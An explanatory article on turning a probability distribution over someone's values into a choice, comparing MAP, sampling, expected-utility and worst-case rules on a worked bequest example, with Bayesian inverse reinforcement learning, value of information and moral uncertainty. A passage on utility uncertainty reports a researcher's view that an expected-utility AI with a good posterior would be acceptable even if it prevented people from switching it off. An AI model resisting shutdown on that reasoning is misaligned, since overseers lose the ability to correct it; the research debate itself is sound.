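# How to act on a probability distribution over values: the most probable hypothesis, sampling, truncated sampling and expected loss

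## What is a posterior over values, and what does it leave undecided?

Trustees, doctors, guardians and software assistants make choices for other people, but they seldom know exactly what those people want. Their evidence, such as remarks, letters and past choices, usually fits more than one account of what the person values. A careful inquiry can therefore end with several accounts and a probability for each. A doctor might put 60 per cent on the view that her unconscious patient cares most about living longer, and 40 per cent on the view that he cares most about going home. In statistics, a probability distribution that takes the evidence into account is called a posterior. A value posterior is one whose hypotheses are about values.

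Decision theory traditionally attached probabilities to facts about the world and treated utilities, the numbers for how good each outcome is, as known. Chajewska and Koller (2000), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, argued that a person's utility for an outcome is also unknown, and that a decision maker can put a probability distribution on it as on any other unknown quantity. Daniel Dewey proposed a similar idea for artificial agents in 2011. LessWrong's *Value Learning*, an entry on a forum about rationality and AI, quotes his proposal to give an agent "a pool of possible utility functions" with a probability for each, instead of the single utility function used in earlier designs.

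The decision maker still needs a rule for turning the distribution into a choice, and reasonable rules can lead to different choices from the same distribution.

### From evidence to probabilities

The calculation starts from a list of value hypotheses. Each is a candidate account of the person's values in the form of a utility for every option. The inquirer gives each hypothesis h a prior probability P(h), its plausibility before the evidence came in, and then works out how probable the evidence e would be if h were true. That second quantity, P(e | h), is the likelihood. Bayes' rule combines the two:

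P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / [sum over every hypothesis h′ of P(e | h′) × P(h′)]

The denominator only makes the results add up to one. A hypothesis gains probability when the evidence is more likely under it than under the list as a whole. A hypothesis missing from the list has probability zero, and no evidence can change that.

When there is little evidence, the posterior depends heavily on the prior. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first Bayesian treatment of inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to every situation, and in this literature it serves as the utility function. They suggest a uniform prior when we have no idea what the agent wants, a prior that peaks at zero when most situations probably matter little, and a prior that peaks at both ends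 of the reward range when a few situations are goals and the rest are not.

The likelihood needs a theory of how values show up in choices. If people always chose the best option, one slip would rule out the true hypothesis for good. The common assumption is milder: people choose better options more often, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. In the Boltzmann likelihood this takes the form

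P(a | h) = exp(β × u_h(a)) / [sum over every available option b of exp(β × u_h(b))]

where u_h(a) is the utility of option a under h, and β measures how reliably the person picks what is better. At β = 0 every option is equally likely. As β grows, the best option becomes all but certain. With only two options the formula depends on nothing except β times the gap in utility between them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) identifies it with two older models of choice, the multinomial logit and, for pairs, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It remains the standard choice in work as recent as that of Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

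There is an argument for the Boltzmann formula beyond convenience. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, consider a person who settles for an option that is, on average, within some margin of the best. Of all the patterns of choice that meet this condition, the Boltzmann formula has the maximum entropy, which means that it adds the fewest assumptions beyond the condition itself. A wider margin gives a lower β.

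Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), however, in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, call a fixed formula of this sort "rather awkward and hard to justify" and prefer to put a prior directly on how close to optimal the observed behaviour is. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to random-utility models, common in marketing research, as another plausible account of noisy choice, and holds that human motivation does not reduce entirely to preferences or utility functions. Systematic errors are the more practical worry. People overrate their chances or weigh losses more heavily than gains, and *Human irrationality* (2021) gives each of these biases its own model, separate from Boltzmann noise. According to *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), if the Boltzmann model cannot explain what people do even when their reward is known, it cannot recover the right reward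 from behaviour alone. One remedy, in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), is to let β vary and give less weight to judgements that are probably biased.

A posterior of 0.4 for a hypothesis always depends on the list of hypotheses, the prior and the model of error. This is one reason to examine later how each rule performs when the posterior is wrong.

### Where such posteriors come from

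The oldest way to learn a person's values is to ask them how good or bad each outcome would be. This is called utility elicitation, and it is slow. Chajewska and Koller studied choices about prenatal testing, where the test, the diagnosis, the risk of miscarriage and the prospect of later pregnancies combine into 108 outcomes. Even without the very unlikely ones, 66 remained. Interviewers got through about ten an hour, and tired respondents began to contradict themselves. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) accept that full knowledge of a person's utilities is often out of reach. They start with a distribution over utility functions and use the person's answers to narrow it.

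Inverse reinforcement learning infers values from behaviour, but the same behaviour can fit more than one set of values. Ramachandran and Amir give a small example in which an agent keeps returning to one situation, where chance decides whether its next move leaves it there or takes it to one of two others. At least three reward functions explain this behaviour, each with the reward in a different place. Arora and Doshi (2018) note in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, since no action is then a mistake. Bajgar and colleagues stress that the ambiguity would remain even with unlimited observation, and real records are short, which adds further uncertainty. They also observe that most systems used on real roads and robots keep only one best estimate of the reward. Computing the full posterior has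 required too much computation for large problems.

Pairwise comparisons are now a familiar source of evidence about values because developers use them to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of two answers they prefer, and developers fit a reward function to these preferences. A Bayesian version keeps the whole distribution over reward functions. According to the description of the lecture *Exact Bayesian Pairwise Preference Learning and Inference on the Uniform Convex Polytope*, one can use such a distribution to estimate the expected utility of a decision or the probability of a preference nobody has yet observed. Jeon and colleagues treat comparisons, demonstrations, spoken instructions and even switching a robot off as choices from a set of options. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the robot can treat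 this as a comparison between the two. However, the observer often has to guess the set of options, and a wrong guess distorts the inference.

Moral philosophy has a different kind of posterior, in which the hypotheses are moral theories and the probabilities are credences, the degrees of belief a person reaches by weighing arguments. There is usually no β or explicit likelihood, but the problem of how to choose when probability is spread over several hypotheses is the same.

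### A bequest with four readings

A trustee has to spend a bequest for a client who has died. Her letters permit four readings of what she valued, and the trustee has assigned a probability to each. The money can go to a museum, a nature reserve, medical research or a mixed fund that spreads it across several causes. The entries are utilities from 0 to 10, and for now one unit means the same under every reading.

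| Value hypothesis | Probability | A: museum | B: nature reserve | C: medical research | D: mixed fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.4 | 10 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| h2 | 0.3 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| h3 | 0.2 | 4 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| h4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Each of the four options is the answer under some rule.

- The MAP rule (maximum a posteriori) is to take the most probable hypothesis and do what is best under it. That is h1, so the money goes to the museum.
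- The most-probably-best rule is to choose the option with the highest total probability of being the best one. The reserve is best under h2 and h3, which together have 0.5, against 0.4 for the museum and 0.1 for medical research.
- The expected-utility rule is to average each option's utility over the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. Medical research comes to 6.4, the reserve to 5.4, the mixed fund to 5.0 and the museum to 4.8.
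- Worst-case rules look at how badly an option could turn out. The lowest utility is 0 for the museum and the reserve, 1 for medical research and 5 for the mixed fund, so the mixed fund wins.

How much the rules disagree depends on the posterior. Suppose the trustee found an old cheque showing that the client, when asked to choose between the museum and the reserve, gave to the reserve. With β at 0.2, the Boltzmann likelihood of that choice is 0.14 under h1, 0.88 under h2, 0.77 under h3 and 0.50 under h4. Bayes' rule updates the probabilities of the four hypotheses to 0.11, 0.50, 0.29 and 0.10. The reserve is now best under the most probable hypothesis, has a 0.80 probability of being best, and has the highest expected utility, at about 8.1. The three rules based on these criteria disagreed before but now all lead to the reserve, and only the worst-case rules still lead to the mixed fund.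 With β at 1, the same cheque would push the probability of h1 below one in ten thousand, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one donation and an assumption about how carefully she chose. The trustee has no such cheque, however, and has to decide using the original table.

### Choosing a hypothesis and choosing an action

The MAP rule has two steps, deciding what the client valued and then acting on it. The other three rules choose among the options directly. Ramachandran and Amir treat estimating the reward and choosing a course of action as separate tasks. They judge an estimate by how close it is to the true reward, and a course of action by how little value it loses under the true reward.

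A good answer to one can be a poor answer to the other. Arora and Doshi explain that two reward functions may agree almost everywhere and still lead to very different behaviour because they differ in a few situations. Conversely, large uncertainty about values may be harmless. A trustee who was sure that either h2 or h3 was true, but could not tell which, would fund the reserve either way. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* makes the general point that a decision maker can usually find the best decision without fully knowing the user's preferences, and can safely ignore details that would improve the choice too little to justify the effort of learning them.

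A trustee who picks one reading and then optimises for it will also never choose the mixed fund, however they pick the reading, because the fund is not the best option under any of them. They will choose medical research only if they pick h4, the least probable of the four readings, even though medical research is a strong second under h1 and h2.

Keeping only the most probable hypothesis, the MAP estimate, also rules out asking. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) reports 1,000 simulations of a robot with three possible actions, one of which is to defer to a human. When the robot kept only the MAP estimate of the human's preferences, deferring was never its best action, and the paper proves that this holds for a robot that represents no uncertainty. Versions that kept some approximation of the posterior did defer, and they differed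 little from one another. These results are for one model, but the reason applies more generally, since a decision maker who treats a best guess as certain expects to learn nothing by asking.

### One person in doubt, or a population that disagrees

The numbers 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 could also describe how a group's members are divided among the four sets of values. Suppose the money belongs to a club of 100 members, of whom 40 hold the values in h1, 30 those in h2, 20 those in h3 and 10 those in h4. The table and every calculation made from it would be the same.

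In the club, though, the numbers are shares of the members rather than probabilities. At most one reading of the client's letters is right, and further evidence could raise its probability towards 1. In the club all four hypotheses are true of somebody, and a better survey would only make the shares more exact. If the trustee funds the museum, there is a 0.4 probability that the client would have got nothing she valued, whereas if the club funds it, 40 members certainly get nothing they value, and they can object.

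A single model often covers both meanings. Chajewska and Koller model a population as a mix of types, where people of the same type have statistically similar utilities. The shares of the types describe the population, and they also serve as the prior for a new patient whose type is unknown. Her answers then update that prior. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf likewise use one statistical model for a single expert who performs several tasks and for several experts who perform the same task with different preferences.

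Choice data can make firm disagreement between people look like mild noise in one person's choices. Suppose 60 per cent of a crowd firmly prefer X to Y, the rest firmly prefer Y, and each person gives one verdict. A single Boltzmann model fitted to these verdicts puts β times the utility gap at about 0.41, the same value it would give for one person who finds X slightly better and wavers. The posterior then doesn't represent the 40 per cent's firm preference for Y, so no rule for acting on that posterior can take it into account.

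### Four standards for comparing the rules

The first standard is expected result, the utility a rule achieves on average if the posterior is right. No rule can score higher on it than the expected-utility rule, which maximises that quantity. Using this standard alone would therefore decide the comparison in advance. The averages also require a common scale for utilities across hypotheses.

Decisiveness is how reliably a rule gives the same choice when someone reapplies it to the same posterior. All four rules above are fully decisive, except when options tie. A trustee could instead draw one reading at random, according to the probabilities, and act on it. That trustee would fund the reserve in 50 per cent of draws, the museum in 40 per cent and medical research in 10 per cent, so an auditor who repeated the draw could well get a different beneficiary.

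A choice is robust if little is lost when the posterior is wrong or an improbable hypothesis turns out to be true. Regret is a useful measure of this loss. Under a given hypothesis, it is the utility of the best option minus the utility of the chosen option. The largest possible regret is 10 for both the museum and the reserve, 9 for medical research and 5 for the mixed fund. Medical research has the highest average, but its worst case, h3, is almost as bad as the museum's worst case.

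Fairness concerns what people with less common values receive, whether as a chance of getting their way or as a share of the result. It matters most when the probabilities are shares of a population. The ten club members who hold h4 have a claim on the club's money, but no one has a similar claim on the client's money just because one reading of her letters has a one-in-ten probability.

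## What does maximising expected utility over the posterior recommend?

Medical research is the best use of the bequest on average across the four readings of the client's letters, even though it is best under only one of them, which has a probability of 0.1. A general rule of Bayesian statistics, which covers estimates as well as actions, explains why.

Write L(a, h) for the loss from choosing a when hypothesis h is true. The Bayes decision rule is to choose the a with the smallest posterior expected loss:

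[sum over every hypothesis h of P(h | e) × L(a, h)]

The rule can't be applied without a loss function. One natural choice is regret, the utility of the best option minus the utility of the chosen one. The best option's utility under each hypothesis doesn't depend on what the trustee chooses, so the option with the lowest expected regret always has the highest expected utility. In the bequest, the best option is worth 10 under every reading, so expected regret is 10 minus expected utility: 3.6 for medical research, 4.6 for the reserve, 5.0 for the mixed fund and 5.2 for the museum.

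### Losses on estimates and losses on actions

Statistics textbooks mostly apply the Bayes rule to estimates. The decision maker names a hypothesis or a number and incurs a penalty for being wrong, and the form of the penalty determines which summary of the posterior is best.

- Under 0-1 loss the penalty is 1 for any wrong guess and 0 for the right one. The expected loss from guessing h is 1 − P(h | e), so the best guess is the most probable hypothesis, the mode. This argument needs discrete hypotheses. On a continuous scale every exact value has probability zero, and the statistician has to allow a small margin around the guess.
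- Under absolute loss the penalty is the distance between the guess and the truth. Raising the guess slightly adds to the penalty if the truth lies below it and reduces the penalty if the truth lies above. It pays to go on raising the guess while more than half the probability lies above it, which leads to the median.
- Under squared loss the penalty is the square of that distance. The expected penalty equals the variance of the unknown quantity plus the squared distance from the guess to the mean. Only the second part depends on the guess, and it is zero at the mean.

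The utility of funding the museum, for example, is 10 with probability 0.4, 4 with probability 0.2 and 0 with probability 0.4. Its mean is 4.8, its median is 4, and its modes are 0 and 10.

Ramachandran and Amir use the mean and the median in this way to estimate a reward function. They consider the mean more representative than the MAP estimate when the posterior has several peaks. Other researchers object to using the mean to estimate reward, and their objection is part of the case for the MAP rule.

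A good estimate of the hypothesis is not enough to decide where the money should go. 0-1 loss on hypotheses penalises mistaking h2 for h3 as much as mistaking h1 for h2, even though the first mistake does no harm, since the reserve is best under both h2 and h3. If the trustee instead applies 0-1 loss to the options, with a penalty of 1 for choosing any option but the best, the Bayes rule becomes the most-probably-best rule and selects the reserve. With regret as the loss, the Bayes rule selects medical research.

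The MAP rule, the most-probably-best rule and the expected-utility rule all minimise an expected loss under the same posterior, but they use different loss functions. Both versions of 0-1 loss ignore the size of a mistake. If h2 is true, medical research gives the client 8 out of a possible 10 and the museum gives her nothing, but 0-1 loss on options counts both as equally wrong. A trustee who cares how well the money serves the client has good reason to use regret as the loss function instead.

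Averaging utilities also differs from averaging recommendations. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (Kinjo, 2026) studies a different problem, how to find a small change to someone's details, such as income, that would reverse a model's decision about them. If the loss is the squared distance between the chosen change and one drawn from the posterior, the choice with the lowest expected loss is the posterior mean. When two quite different changes would each reverse the decision, the mean may fall between them and fail to reverse it. One remedy Kinjo mentions is to choose only among the sampled changes. The expected-utility rule avoids this problem because it averages the utilities of each available option, not the options themselves.

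### The bequest in full

Each entry below is an option's utility under a reading, multiplied by the probability of that reading.

| Option | h1 (0.4) | h2 (0.3) | h3 (0.2) | h4 (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: museum | 4.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 4.8 |
| B: nature reserve | 0.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 5.4 |
| C: medical research | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 6.4 |
| D: mixed fund | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

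Medical research gets 5.2 of its 6.4 points from h1 and h2, under which it is second best. The museum does very well under h1 and the reserve under h2 and h3, but each does badly under hypotheses with a substantial share of the probability. The expected-utility rule counts how well an option does even where it isn't the best, so an option that is rarely the best can still have the highest expected utility.

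The result is fairly sensitive to the probabilities. If the trustee moved about 0.07 of probability from h1 to h3, medical research and the reserve would tie at 6.0. Few people could defend a judgement about a dead client's letters that precisely. But near the tie the two options have almost the same expected utility, so choosing the wrong one because of a small error in the probabilities would reduce expected utility only slightly.

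### Why no lottery has a higher expected utility

Could the trustee do better by leaving the choice partly to chance? Suppose they draw option a with probability q(a). If h is true, the lottery's expected utility is the sum of q(a) × u_h(a) over the options. Averaging this over the hypotheses and changing the order of the two sums gives

EU(lottery) = [sum over every option a of q(a) × EU(a)]

where EU(a) is the expected utility of a under the posterior. The right-hand side is a weighted average of the options' expected utilities, and a weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it. The lottery equals the best single option only if every option it might select is tied for first place. A fair coin toss between medical research and the reserve, for instance, is worth 5.9, which is 0.5 less than simply funding medical research.

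The proof holds for any posterior, any number of options and any lottery, as long as the draw reveals nothing about the client's values. It assumes the trustee chooses once and the lottery matters only through the option it selects. Someone who values a fair chance for its own sake, or who hopes to learn from trying different options, has reasons for randomising that the proof does not address.

### Planning for the average reward

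The bequest is a single decision, but in inverse reinforcement learning an agent makes a long series of decisions, each of which affects the situation it faces next. A policy specifies an action for every situation, and the number of possible policies is usually enormous. Finding the one with the highest expected utility over a whole posterior of reward functions looks much harder than finding the best policy for one known reward function.

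Ramachandran and Amir prove that once an agent knows the posterior mean reward, maximising expected utility over the posterior is no harder than planning for a single known reward function. Their setting is a Markov decision process, in which the next situation depends only on the present one and the action taken. Each situation has a reward, and later rewards count for less by a constant discount factor. The posterior mean reward function, R̄, gives each situation the average of its possible rewards, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The policy loss of a policy π under a reward function R is the value of the best policy for R minus the value of π, both measured under R. They prove that a policy that is optimal for R̄ has the lowest expected policy loss over the posterior.

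The proof has three steps. First, for a given starting situation, the value of a policy is linear in the rewards:

V(π, R) = [sum over every situation s of w_π(s) × R(s)]

Here w_π(s) is the expected number of visits to s under policy π, with later visits discounted. It depends on the policy and on how the world works but not on R.

Second, because the weights do not depend on R, the average of V(π, R) over the posterior is V(π, R̄). The policy with the highest average value is therefore optimal for R̄.

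Third, the value of the best policy for R does not depend on the policy the agent adopts. Minimising the expected policy loss is therefore the same as maximising the expected value, and a policy optimal for R̄ does both.

The published theorem is broader than this proof. It covers losses at many starting situations, combined into one number by any p-norm. The proof works if there is one starting situation or if the losses are added (p = 1), but it fails for the Euclidean norm (p = 2), which gives extra weight to large losses.

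Suppose, for example, that two hypotheses, X and Y, are equally probable. In one starting situation, action a loses 10 under X and action b loses 11 under Y. In the other, action c loses 11 under X and action d loses 10 under Y. Planning for the mean reward selects a and d, and the Euclidean loss is 10 whichever hypothesis is true. Choosing a and c instead gives a Euclidean loss of about 14.9 under X and none under Y, for a lower average of about 7.4. The theorem still holds for the ordinary question of how much value a policy loses on average.

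In practice, the agent can draw reward functions from the posterior, average them and plan only once. Ramachandran and Amir tested this on random problems with 10 to 1,000 situations. They observed two kinds of imperfect agent, one that had stopped learning slightly short of the best policy and one that planned a fixed number of steps ahead, slightly short of the problem's full horizon. Their method came closer to the true rewards than an earlier algorithm by Ng and Russell, and its policies lost less value.

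These results don't isolate the benefit of averaging. The paper shows that, for a perfect and fully observed expert, the earlier algorithm is equivalent to a MAP estimate with a prior peaked at zero. The new method used a uniform prior and allowed for expert error, and either change could explain part of the improvement.

The theorem also requires rewards to share a common scale. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that multiplying a reward function by any positive number leaves its best policy unchanged but can make the policy loss arbitrarily large or small. They fix the scale by requiring the absolute values of the weights on each situation's features to sum to one. The theorem further assumes that the agent will learn nothing more about the rewards while it acts. Its policies can respond to changes in the situation,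 but not to new information about what the person values.

### Treating an average as a utility function

The same argument works for choices with uncertain outcomes. Suppose decision d leads to outcome s with probability P(s | d), and the decision maker is also unsure which utility function u is correct. There are now two averages to take, one over outcomes and one over utility functions:

EEU(d) = [sum over every u of P(u) × (sum over every s of P(s | d) × u(s))]

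EEU stands for expected expected utility. If the probabilities of the outcomes do not depend on which utility function is correct, the decision maker can first average the utility functions into a single function ū, where ū(s) is the mean utility of outcome s. EEU(d) is then the ordinary expected utility of d under ū. Chajewska and colleagues use this shortcut in their work on prenatal testing. They enter the mean utility of each outcome into a standard decision model and solve it as if the patient's utilities were known.

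The extra average is simple to calculate but harder to justify. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, a utility function represents a person's preferences among gambles. Adding a constant to the function, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves those preferences unchanged. Two analysts could therefore represent each hypothesis correctly with different numbers and reach different decisions after averaging.

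Boutilier (2003) addresses this problem in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*. He notes that games with incomplete information, in which players are unsure of one another's aims, also rely on a distribution over utility functions, as do several methods of preference elicitation. Because decisions based on expected expected utility are sensitive to how the utility functions are represented, Boutilier uses the axioms of decision theory to find the conditions under which the procedure makes sense. The axioms that justify averaging over outcomes for one known utility function do not by themselves justify averaging over several possible utility functions.

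Work on elicitation usually deals with this by convention. Chajewska and colleagues give the best possible outcome a utility of 1 and the worst 0 for every patient. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* uses the same range. It notes in a footnote that the average needs "calibration assumptions" and suggests that doubtful readers think of the utilities as expected amounts of money. The foundations received little attention for a long time. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, credits Cyert and DeGroot with the theory of initially uncertain preferences and says few people had developed it since.

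In *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, michaelcohen (2023) argues that uncertainty about its goals does not by itself make an agent more cautious. If the average is legitimate, an agent that expects no future observation to change its beliefs will act exactly as if it were certain of the averaged utility function.

In the bequest example, a second trustee could be certain that the client valued the museum at 4.8, the reserve at 5.4, medical research at 6.4 and the mixed fund at 5.0. If neither trustee expects more evidence, both will fund medical research, and nobody could tell from their choice which of them was in doubt.

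According to michaelcohen, an agent holds back because of the prospect of learning more. He measures this expected information gain by how far the agent expects its future beliefs to diverge from its present ones, and says it soon falls to nearly zero. Rohin Shah, another researcher, replies that the theorem michaelcohen cites covers only the limit, not how quickly the agent reaches it.

Shah agrees that uncertainty about utility matters only while there is something left to learn. His doubts are about the posterior, because it is hard to ensure that the hypotheses include the true one and hard to choose the right likelihood for interpreting what people do. He thinks maximising expected utility would be fine if someone solved both problems, even if the AI system then prevented people from switching it off. He describes such a system as "aligned but not corrigible", meaning it has the right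 goals but does not accept correction.

His reply depends on the quality of the posterior. If the distribution is badly wrong and the agent expects to learn nothing more, its remaining uncertainty gives it no reason to let anyone intervene.

### What it is worth to ask first

Suppose a friend of the client knows for certain which reading is correct. After asking the friend, the trustee can choose an option worth 10 whichever reading that is. Without asking, the trustee's best option has an expected value of 6.4. Learning the true hypothesis first is therefore worth 10 − 6.4 = 3.6, and the trustee should consult the friend if doing so lowers the payoff by less than that. Decision theorists call this amount the value of perfect information. It always equals the expected regret of the best option available without asking.

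Most inquiries reveal less. The value of a question is the expected utility of the best choice after the answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus the expected utility of the best choice now. Before costs it can never be negative, since the trustee remains free to ignore the answer and fund medical research. In the bequest, truthful answers to different questions have very different values:

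| What the trustee finds out | Expected utility after the answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether h1 is true | 9.0 | 2.6 |
| Whether h2 is true | 7.8 | 1.4 |
| Whether h3 is true | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| Whether h4 is true | 6.4 | 0 |
| Which hypothesis is true | 10.0 | 3.6 |

In the first row, h1 has a probability of 0.4. If it is true, the trustee funds the museum and achieves a utility of 10. If it is false, the reserve is the best choice, with an expected utility of about 8.3. The average of the two, weighted by probability, is 9.0.

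The question about h4 has no value, even if the answer would reduce uncertainty, because no answer would give the trustee a reason to switch from medical research. Medical research is best if h4 is true and ties with the reserve if h4 is false.

An answer is also worth less if it may be wrong. If the friend's report on h1 is correct only 80 per cent of the time, whether or not h1 is true, the report's value falls from 2.6 to about 1.0.

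Chajewska and colleagues turn this calculation into a procedure for interviewing patients. Each question is a standard gamble, in which the patient chooses between getting a given outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. At each step the program finds the best strategy for the current mean utilities, asks the question with the highest value of information and uses the answer to update the distribution. Chajewska and colleagues prove, at first for outcomes with independent utilities, that the best value of p always lies where two strategies tie. The interview ends when the expected loss from following the current recommendation falls below a chosen threshold. The program estimates that loss by drawing utility functions from the posterior, finding the best strategy for each and averaging the recommended strategy's shortfall.

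However, judging questions one at a time can be misleading. In the bequest, the question about h4 is worth nothing alone. Suppose the trustee first asks whether h1 is true and, if it is not, then asks whether h4 is true. The answers always identify an option worth 10. The second question raises the expected utility from 9.0 to 10.0, so it is worth 1.0 in this sequence.

*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* addresses this weakness by planning questions and decisions together. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models sequential choices when part of the situation is hidden, here the user's utility function. Each question carries a penalty and changes only the system's beliefs, while a final decision ends the process. A program that looks only one question ahead will stop asking if no single answer could change its decision, even when two answers together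 would improve the decision by more than the penalty for asking.

Planning of this kind requires the whole posterior. The four mean utilities are enough to show that medical research is the best immediate choice, but not to calculate the 3.6 that the trustee could gain by asking.

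## What if the hypotheses do not measure value on the same scale?

Medical research ranks first in the bequest with an expected utility of 6.4, which is a probability-weighted sum of its utilities under four hypotheses. That sum is meaningful only if one unit of utility is worth the same under all four, and the client's choices could not show that it is.

Choices reveal everything about a utility function except its zero and its unit. Under h3, for example, the client would be indifferent between the mixed fund for certain and a gamble with a 4/9 chance of funding the reserve and a 5/9 chance of funding medical research, since both have an expected utility of 5. If every h3 utility were multiplied by ten, both would come to 50, and if 100 were added to each instead, both would come to 105. Even someone who saw every choice the client made, including choices between gambles, could not tell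 these versions of h3 apart.

Adding a constant to one hypothesis does not affect the expected-utility rule, because it raises every option by the same amount. Changing the unit does:

| Option | Expected utility, original units | Expected utility, h3 multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|
| A: museum | 4.8 | 12.0 |
| B: nature reserve | 5.4 | 23.4 |
| C: medical research | 6.4 | 8.2 |
| D: mixed fund | 5.0 | 14.0 |

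Medical research drops from first place to last. It would have lost first place with a much smaller change, since the reserve overtakes it once the h3 utilities are multiplied by about 1.6.

The MAP rule still leads to the museum. Posterior sampling, which draws one reading at random and acts on it, still leads to the reserve half the time. These rules depend only on which option is best under each hypothesis, and rescaling never changes that. But a trustee who maximises the lowest utility switches to medical research, because its minimum rises from 1 to 7, above the mixed fund's 5.

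Modelling choices as noisy does not solve the problem either. In the Boltzmann formula β multiplies utility, so multiplying the utilities by ten and dividing β by ten fits the evidence equally well. An inquirer who uses the same β for every hypothesis fixes a common scale, but that scale measures how consistently the client chose, which may have little to do with how much she cared.

### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

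Moral philosophers face the same difficulty when they are unsure which moral theory is true. They call the strength of the reasons for choosing an option its choiceworthiness. An option's expected choiceworthiness is its average choiceworthiness across moral theories, weighted by the credence in each, just as expected utility is an average across value hypotheses. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that a conscientious person should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness whenever the theories share a scale.

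Part of their case rests on examples where hedging seems right. MacAskill's *Normative Uncertainty* (2014) describes a doctor, Susan, who has one vial of a drug and three patients, a man and two chimpanzees. Curing the man is worth 100. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as human welfare. If she splits the drug, she almost cures the man, which is worth 99, and half cures each chimpanzee. Splitting is therefore worth 99 if chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and 199 if it counts equally, for an average of 149. Treating only the man is worth 100 either way, and treating only the chimpanzees is worth 0 or 200, so each averages 100. (MacAskill's table has 0 for treating only the man if chimpanzees count, but splitting still has the highest average.) Splitting is not the best option under either view, but each alternative risks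 a serious wrong for a gain of only 1.

MacAskill and colleagues also argue, from consistency, that moral doubt should fall under the same decision theory as other doubt. People use one theory for doubts about the weather, biology and mathematics. Someone who has never looked up the thousandth digit of π should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if that digit is a 7, even though the digit could not have been different. They also imagine Sophie, who is sure that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt concerns what chickens experience or what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to work hard to classify her doubt before ordering dinner, which seems absurd.

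This argument supports treating the two kinds of uncertainty alike, but it does not provide a common scale. *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) gives an example in which the scale determines which option is best. A lottery winner has 0.4 credence in an impartial theory, under which a malaria charity scores 1,000 and her family 10, and 0.6 in a family-centred theory, under which they score 40 and 60. The charity has the higher expected score, 424 to 40. But dividing the impartial theory's scores by 100, to 10 and 0.1, would leave that theory's preferences unchanged, and the family would then have the higher expected score, about 36 to 28.

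### Where a common scale might come from

Using something on which two theories agree as a common unit can give inconsistent exchange rates between them, as MacAskill and colleagues show. Utilitarianism, in the form they consider, adds up everyone's wellbeing, while prioritarianism gives extra weight to gains for the worse off. Suppose that wellbeing is years of life and that the prioritarian takes the square root of each person's total. A drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years each. Under both theories, saving both women is twice as good as saving one, so saving one looks like a shared unit. If they are both 16, saving one is worth 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian, an exchange rate of 9 to 1. If they are both 64, it is still worth 9 to the utilitarian but only √73 − √64, about 0.54, to the prioritarian, a rate of about 17 to 1.

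Some philosophers conclude from such cases that comparisons between theories are impossible. MacAskill and colleagues reply that some comparisons are easy. Two utilitarians may agree about human welfare and disagree only about whether animals count. Holding the value of a human life constant across their theories is then natural, and it makes the stakes higher if animals count. A world with 100 people and 800 animals might be worth 100 under the theory that counts only humans and 500 under the theory that also counts animals.

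That example also counts against structural accounts, which derive the common scale from the pattern of values each theory assigns, such as the range from best to worst. If both theories must be scaled to a range of 100, the 100 people are worth 100 under one theory and only 20 under the other, even though the theories disagree only about animals.

MacAskill and colleagues prefer a universal scale. They hold that choiceworthiness is a real quantity, like mass, and that rival theories assign different amounts of it to an option. Two theories can then rank every option and gamble the same way but differ in how much is at stake. They call the theory with the higher stakes an amplified version of the other. For example, someone who used to value her family above strangers might become impartial because she decides that family ties add no value, or because she comes to see every stranger as family.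 She ranks options the same way in both cases, but strangers' lives matter more to her in the second.

On this view the trustee should treat "h3" and "h3 multiplied by ten" as separate hypotheses and divide the probability of 0.2 between them. The reserve becomes the best option once the tenfold version gets more than about 6 per cent of that 0.2, or a little over 0.012 of the whole posterior. Few trustees could say whether the right figure was above or below that. Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022) makes the corresponding objection about moral theories. The standard arguments for utilitarianism, for instance, support its ranking of options but give no reason to prefer one amplification to another. If the trustee can only divide the probability arbitrarily, the resulting expected value is arbitrary too.

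Makins suggests taking the numbers from the agent's desires instead, since decision theory usually starts from what an agent wants. The agent asks how much she would desire each option if a given theory were true, so all the numbers measure one person's desires. This method suits someone deciding for herself better than it suits a trustee, whose own enthusiasm for medical research should not affect how much the client's possible love of it counts.

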